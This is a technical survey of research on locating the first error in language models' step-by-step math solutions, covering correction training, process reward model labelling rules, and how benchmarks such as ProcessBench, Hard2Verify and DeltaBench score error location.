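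Other evidence also favours cutting a solution off early. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026 and sampled 16 continuations from each of ten points. In its examples, continuations from early points often succeeded, but the success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low for later points. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives an example where a model kept the first 75% of a wrong solution, continued with similar reasoning and reached another wrong answer.

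Cutting a solution at an exact point helps less when the system has to find that point itself. Chen, Yu and colleagues trained a small model to predict where to cut and how strongly to change course. With a 4-billion-parameter solving model, this method averaged 56.4%, compared with 52.7% to 54.1% for cuts at fixed points. With GPT-OSS-20B, it beat fixed cuts by about one point. With the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, backtracking averaged 79.2% across five benchmarks, below the 80.6% for ordinary attempts. The researchers attribute this to locating the cut imperfectly and disrupting solutions that were nearly right.

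### Training models to correct from the first error

Yang, Bai and colleagues also trained the model on their replacements so that it would learn to write better steps without a reference. They kept only replacements from which at least one of 32 continuations succeeded, which left 1,076 problems. Each example contained the correct prefix and the replacement, but not the continuation.

They compared this design with three alternatives on 235 problems:

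| Training examples | Problems solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and replacement, filtered | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, without filtering | 196 | 5.06% |
| Replacement without its prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Prefix, replacement and continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

Adding the continuation nearly halved the number of problems solved. The continuation was correct, so misleading text cannot explain this result. The researchers suggest that imitating whole solutions narrowed the range of solutions the model tried.

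The original model averaged 25.1 on four sets of difficult problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to 32.0, and training on single-step replacements first raised it to 34.9. The model trained on rewrites of entire wrong solutions before reinforcement learning averaged 28.7. Replacing a single step was the better preparation, but reinforcement learning produced most of the total gain.

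In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that each contain a solution that stops at its first error, then a sentence recognising the mistake, then a correct solution. GPT-4o wrote the corrections in two ways. In "fix and continue", it repaired the wrong step and carried on with the same method. In "fresh and restart", it criticised the mistake and solved the problem again from the beginning, preferably by a different method.

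One of their problems shows why a restart can be better. It gives x + y = √3 and x² + y² = 5, and asks for x³ + y³. A solver who tries to find x and y separately must solve a quadratic equation and then cube two awkward roots. Correcting an error in one root leaves all of that work to do. A fresh solution can use the identity (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² to find that xy = −1, and then

x³ + y³ = (x + y)(x² − xy + y²) = √3 × (5 + 1) = 6√3.

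The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 89,000 examples, then left out parts of the method in turn. The table shows its accuracy on two of the test sets.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of correction | 79.2 | 38.3 |
| No fresh restarts | 75.2 | 34.4 |
| No fresh restarts, same number of examples | 75.7 | 34.1 |
| Mistakes not cut off at the first error | 69.4 | 22.8 |

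Adding fresh restarts improved accuracy by about four points, and the number of examples did not explain the gain. Pan and colleagues did not train a model on restarts alone, so the comparison supports mixing kinds of correction but does not show which kind is better.

Cutting the mistakes short mattered much more. Without the cut, accuracy on MATH was only a few points above the 19.3% that the same model reached after ordinary training on correct solutions. This is strong evidence for stopping at the first error in this kind of training data, but it does not show that stopping helps a model read someone else's solution, because a model trained on longer mistakes may also learn to write longer mistakes before correcting them.

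*CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives further evidence for starting at the first error. It trained a small model to diagnose faults and illnesses and to reason about legal cases. A larger model used the known conclusion and a set of domain rules to find the first step in the small model's reasoning that broke a rule. The small model kept the earlier steps and practised only from that step on. After this training, its reasoning was fully valid in 83.2% of cases, compared with 64.4% when the same rewards applied to its entire response. Starting from a random step gave only 41% of the gain from starting at the first wrong one. But the small model also learned which rule it had broken and which evidence was relevant, so its improvement came from more than knowing where to start.

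## What benchmarks count when a solution contains an error

Benchmarks for error-finding also differ in whether they stop at the first mistake. Some label nothing after it, some show the judging model the whole solution but ask only for the earliest error, and others label every step. A model can score well under one of these rules and badly under another. Checking only the final answer misses flawed solutions that happen to reach the correct answer, which are common on hard problems.

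### Labels that end at the first mistake

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels for training scoring models. People marked each step in solutions to competition problems by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. For about 95% of the labels, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and stopped the labeling at the first negative step.

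Labelling stopped at the first mistake for two reasons. The first was to compare training on step labels with training on verdicts about whole solutions. For a sound solution, both kinds of label give the same information. For a flawed one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. Labels on later steps would have given step training a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret. The second reason was to limit the labellers' effort. If a problem has no easily checked answer, a person can only judge the solution by looking for its first mistake, so marking where it occurs takes little extra work. Neither reason concerns whether later steps confuse a reader.

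*AutoPRM* (2024) had people mark the first significant error in a solution, then counted every later step as incorrect regardless of its content. Each step's label therefore applies to the whole solution up to and including that step.

Ending at the first error has since become common. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes it as how datasets are annotated in practice, and derives a consequence. If every step has the same chance p of being the first to go wrong, the probability that the first error is in step t is

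(1 − p)^(t − 1) × p.

If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong when the steps before it are correct, the chance that the first error falls on step 1 is 10%, on step 2 it is 9%, and on step 3 it is 8.1%. When solutions stop at the first error, each flawed solution contains exactly one wrong step, which is always the last. Such data can train a scoring model, but they are a poor test of whether a model can locate errors. Zheng and colleagues faced this problem when they compared ProcessBench with PRM800K's test set. They counted only 90 complete solutions, all from the test set's first phase, because every solution in the second phase ended at the earliest error.

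A model trained on solutions that stop at the first error can still judge completed ones. Zheng and colleagues trained a scoring model on PRM800K and tested it on the completed solutions in ProcessBench, where its average F1 of 56.5 was the highest of six open scoring models. Its lead may be due more to human labels than to the stopping rule, since at least some of the other models were trained on automatic labels.

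### The earliest error in a whole solution

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote through to a final answer. The judging model sees the whole solution but reports only the earliest wrong step, a rule Zheng and colleagues chose to avoid disputes over later steps.

Experts can disagree even about which step contains the first error. The researchers had three experts check each solution and added up to two more when the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Among the solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the first three experts had agreed on only 48% of those with errors, compared with 80% of those without.

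Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the model names the exact step, and b the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The benchmark's score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

On GSM8K problems, GPT-4o located 70.0% of the first errors and accepted 91.2% of the correct solutions. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two figures, so GPT-4o scored 2 × 70.0 × 91.2 / (70.0 + 91.2), or 79.2. A low result on either measure reduces F1 more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the first errors, which gave it an F1 of 26.8, compared with an ordinary average of 57.8.

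The formula doesn't distinguish between detecting an error and locating it. Suppose one judge flags 90 of 100 flawed solutions but correctly locates the error in only 60, while another flags 60 and correctly locates the error in all of them. For both, a is 60%, although the first misses 10 flawed solutions and the second misses 40.

In the original tests, OpenAI's o1-mini led with an average F1 of 87.9, ahead of GPT-4o's 61.9. Both models date from 2024. Among later results, the scoring model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3 in 2025, and the small Qwen3-8B reached 72.3 in 2026 using Zhou and colleagues' method for adjusting its strictness. Both later scores come from modest open models, so they don't show what the best models of 2026 can do.

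A model can also score low because it was trained with a different definition of an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a model to flag the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity, so this model should often flag a true but unjustified step before the step ProcessBench labels as the first error. The number of flags before that labelled step rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three successive training checkpoints. The researchers think the difference in labelling explains most of their model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they did not test this.

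### A label for every step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) labelled every step of each solution. They gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, of which 780 were incorrect.

Under the labelling rule, a step that relies on an earlier error is also incorrect. In the instructions' example, step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Step 2 is labelled incorrect even though 3 + 5 is 8. Pandit and colleagues took this strict view from mathematics competitions, where only an entirely correct solution earns full marks.

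The rule affects which judges score well. If an eight-step solution goes wrong in step 3 and every later step depends on that result, six steps are incorrect. A judge that flags only step 3 finds the first error but only one of the six incorrect steps. A judge that flags only steps 4 to 8 finds five of the six but misses the first error. The step score also pools the steps of all the solutions, so a long flawed solution counts for more than a short one.

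Pandit and colleagues therefore scored three tasks: labelling each step, judging the whole solution, and identifying the first error. In the table, the first three results columns are percentages and the last is an F1 score out of 100.

| Model | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First error named exactly | Step labels, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 62.7 | 85.8 |
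| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 90.5 | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.1 | 79.7 | 49.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 25.9 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 18.4 |

GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but correctly named the step with the first error in only 63%. Even a strong judge can detect many more errors than it locates, although some of the gap comes from the prompts. The researchers derived the verdicts on whole solutions from the step labels but asked for the first error in a separate prompt. When they derived the first error from the step labels too, GPT-5's F1 for location rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

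The weaker models failed mostly by accepting nearly everything. The percentages for sound solutions are rough because, judging by those percentages, only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct.

Hard2Verify's location task uses the same F1 formula as ProcessBench, but models score much lower on it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 and 2.5. Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions written by stronger models, mostly questions with no short answer to check, and a stricter standard of justification. Any of these differences could account for the lower scores, so the gap is not evidence for or against labelling every step.

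Some datasets are more lenient about errors carried over from earlier steps. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks biology lab protocols, doesn't automatically count a step as wrong because an earlier one was. That suits protocols, where many steps are separate instructions and a wrong temperature in one doesn't affect the wording of the next.

### Mistakes that a later passage withdraws

Reasoning models often try an idea, reject it and start again, so the earliest false line may have no effect on the answer. DeltaBench, which He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, deals with this by dividing the text into sections that each cover one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a calculation. Its 1,236 pieces of reasoning, by models such as DeepSeek-R1, average about 4,400 tokens and 16 sections each.

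Human annotators judged each section separately. If a section contained an error, they recorded its first wrong step, with an explanation and a correction, so one solution can have several "first errors". They also marked where the model began to reconsider its work and whether it did so correctly. A mistake in section 4 and its withdrawal in section 6 are therefore labeled separately, and the withdrawal would not by itself make section 4 correct. The extension that Jia and colleagues sketched for prefix labels would instead let the label return to "correct" after a retraction.

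A judging model has to find all the wrong sections. For each solution, He and colleagues calculated precision, the share of flagged sections that were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong sections that the judge flagged. If a solution has 4 wrong sections and the judge flags 5 sections, including 2 of those 4, its precision is 40%, its recall is 50%, and their harmonic mean is 44%. The benchmark score is the average of these harmonic means over all solutions, and naming the exact step does not raise it.

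GPT-4 Turbo was the best model in early 2025, with an F1 of 40.8. It flagged 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of its flags were right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4 and o1-preview 27.0, so training for long reasoning gave no advantage on this task. Language models that judged the whole text did worse as it grew longer. Scoring models that worked through the text in order were less affected by length but weaker overall. All these models are now old, so their scores are no guide to what current models can do.

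The next table applies each rule to Natalia's completed solution, assuming that both steps fall in the same section for DeltaBench.

| | 48 / 2 = 12 | 48 + 12 = 60 | What the model must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Wrong | No label | A probability for each step |
| ProcessBench | Wrong | No label | Step 0, counting from zero |
| Hard2Verify | Wrong | Wrong | A verdict on each step, or step 0 |
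| DeltaBench | Wrong | No separate label | The section |

### Right answers that follow a wrong step

Suppose Natalia's solution had read "48 / 2 = 12" and then "48 + 12 = 72". The two errors cancel out, so a check of the final answer would pass the solution. Lightman and colleagues worried about such false passes in 2023 because automatic answer checks supplied many of the labels used to train scoring models.

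Right answers are more likely to follow a flawed step on harder problems. In ProcessBench, the share of right answers that followed at least one flawed step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Altogether, 521 of the 2,221 flawed solutions had the right answer.

These counts can also be used to work out how well a judge would do without checking any steps, if it solved every problem correctly and only compared final answers. On ProcessBench, it would reject the 1,700 solutions with wrong answers and accept both the other 521 flawed solutions and all 1,179 sound ones. It would therefore catch 77% of the flawed solutions with no false alarms, but it could not identify a single wrong step. In the 2024 experiment, where GPT-4 had to make sure that the final answer changed, the same judge should have caught nearly every completed solution. This shortcut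 does not work on stopped solutions because they have no final answer to compare.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in reasoning models. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B 146 competition problems with definite answers from the MathOlympiadEval dataset. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but mathematics graduates judged the reasoning sound in only 39.7% of cases, so about half of the right answers rested on flawed reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 right answers had a sound solution. However, the graduates also rejected answers that came from guessing or from spotting a pattern in a few examples, and such a solution may contain no false statement.

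*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) avoided that kind of judgement by giving models the whole procedure. It asked 15 models to carry out between 5 and 95 steps of simple arithmetic and used software to check the values they wrote. Ten of the models showed their steps in at least half of their outputs. For seven of those ten, between 12% and 20% of examples had a right answer despite a wrong intermediate step. Of these models' right answers, 29% to 41% came with at least one wrong or missing step.

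Not all of these cases involve bad reasoning. In one of the procedures, x is 8 and y is 7, and the model must compute

S3 = x + y = 15, S4 = S3 − y = 8, S5 = S4 − y = 1, S6 = S4 − y = 1, S7 = y + S5 = 8.

The answer, S7, doesn't use S6, so an error in S6 wouldn't affect it. Other steps marked wrong had only small rounding errors. Raising the tolerance from 0.1% to 1% increased the share of steps that Magistral Small completed before its first error from 52% to 85%. The software also used the first value a model wrote for each step, so it counted errors that the model later corrected.

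Unlike Hard2Verify, Panda and colleagues called a step correct if it applied the right operation to the model's own earlier values, even if those values were wrong. This suits their aim of measuring whether a model follows instructions, but it means their count of wrong steps can't be compared with Hard2Verify's.

The same seven models also gave a wrong first answer in 11% to 27% of the cases where they got every visible step right. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would group these failures with calculation errors.

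### Reporting results that others can compare

Even the name of a score can mislead. Suppose a judge reads 100 flawed and 100 sound solutions. It rejects 80 of the flawed ones, naming the exact first error in 60, and wrongly rejects 10 of the sound ones. Its F1 depends on whose definition is used:

| Definition | Calculation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Harmonic mean of 60% and 90% | 72.0 |
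| Hard2Verify, whole solutions | Harmonic mean of 80% and 90% | 84.7 |
| MathOlympiadEval, "flawed" as the target | 160 / (160 + 10 + 20) | 84.2 |
| The 2024 experiment, "sound" as the target | 180 / (180 + 20 + 10) | 85.7 |

Researchers should therefore publish the underlying counts as well as the F1. They should also state whether the judging model was given stopped or completed solutions, whether cut solutions still included a final answer, whether the model was told in the prompt that a solution might be unfinished, and how steps that carry an earlier error forward were labeled.

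Where possible, a study should report results both for solutions that stop at the first error and for completed ones. This is easy when the study starts from completed solutions with labelled first errors, because software can cut them at the label. ProcessBench already has 2,221 such solutions. Extending solutions that stop at the error is harder, because someone has to write the rest, and it may not resemble what the original model would have written. Correct solutions also need to be tested both complete and cut at matching steps, so that a model isn't credited with detecting an error when it only noticed that the answer was missing.

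Benchmarks should score error detection, location and correction separately. Researchers can best measure location on completed solutions, or on partial solutions that continue for different lengths past the error. For correction, they should record both whether the model repaired the faulty step and whether it reached the right answer.

Scores from different formats are comparable only when the same model judges versions of the same solutions under the same instructions. Otherwise, a 20-point difference between a test whose solutions stop at the first error and one whose solutions are completed could come from the problems, the prompt or the labelling rule.
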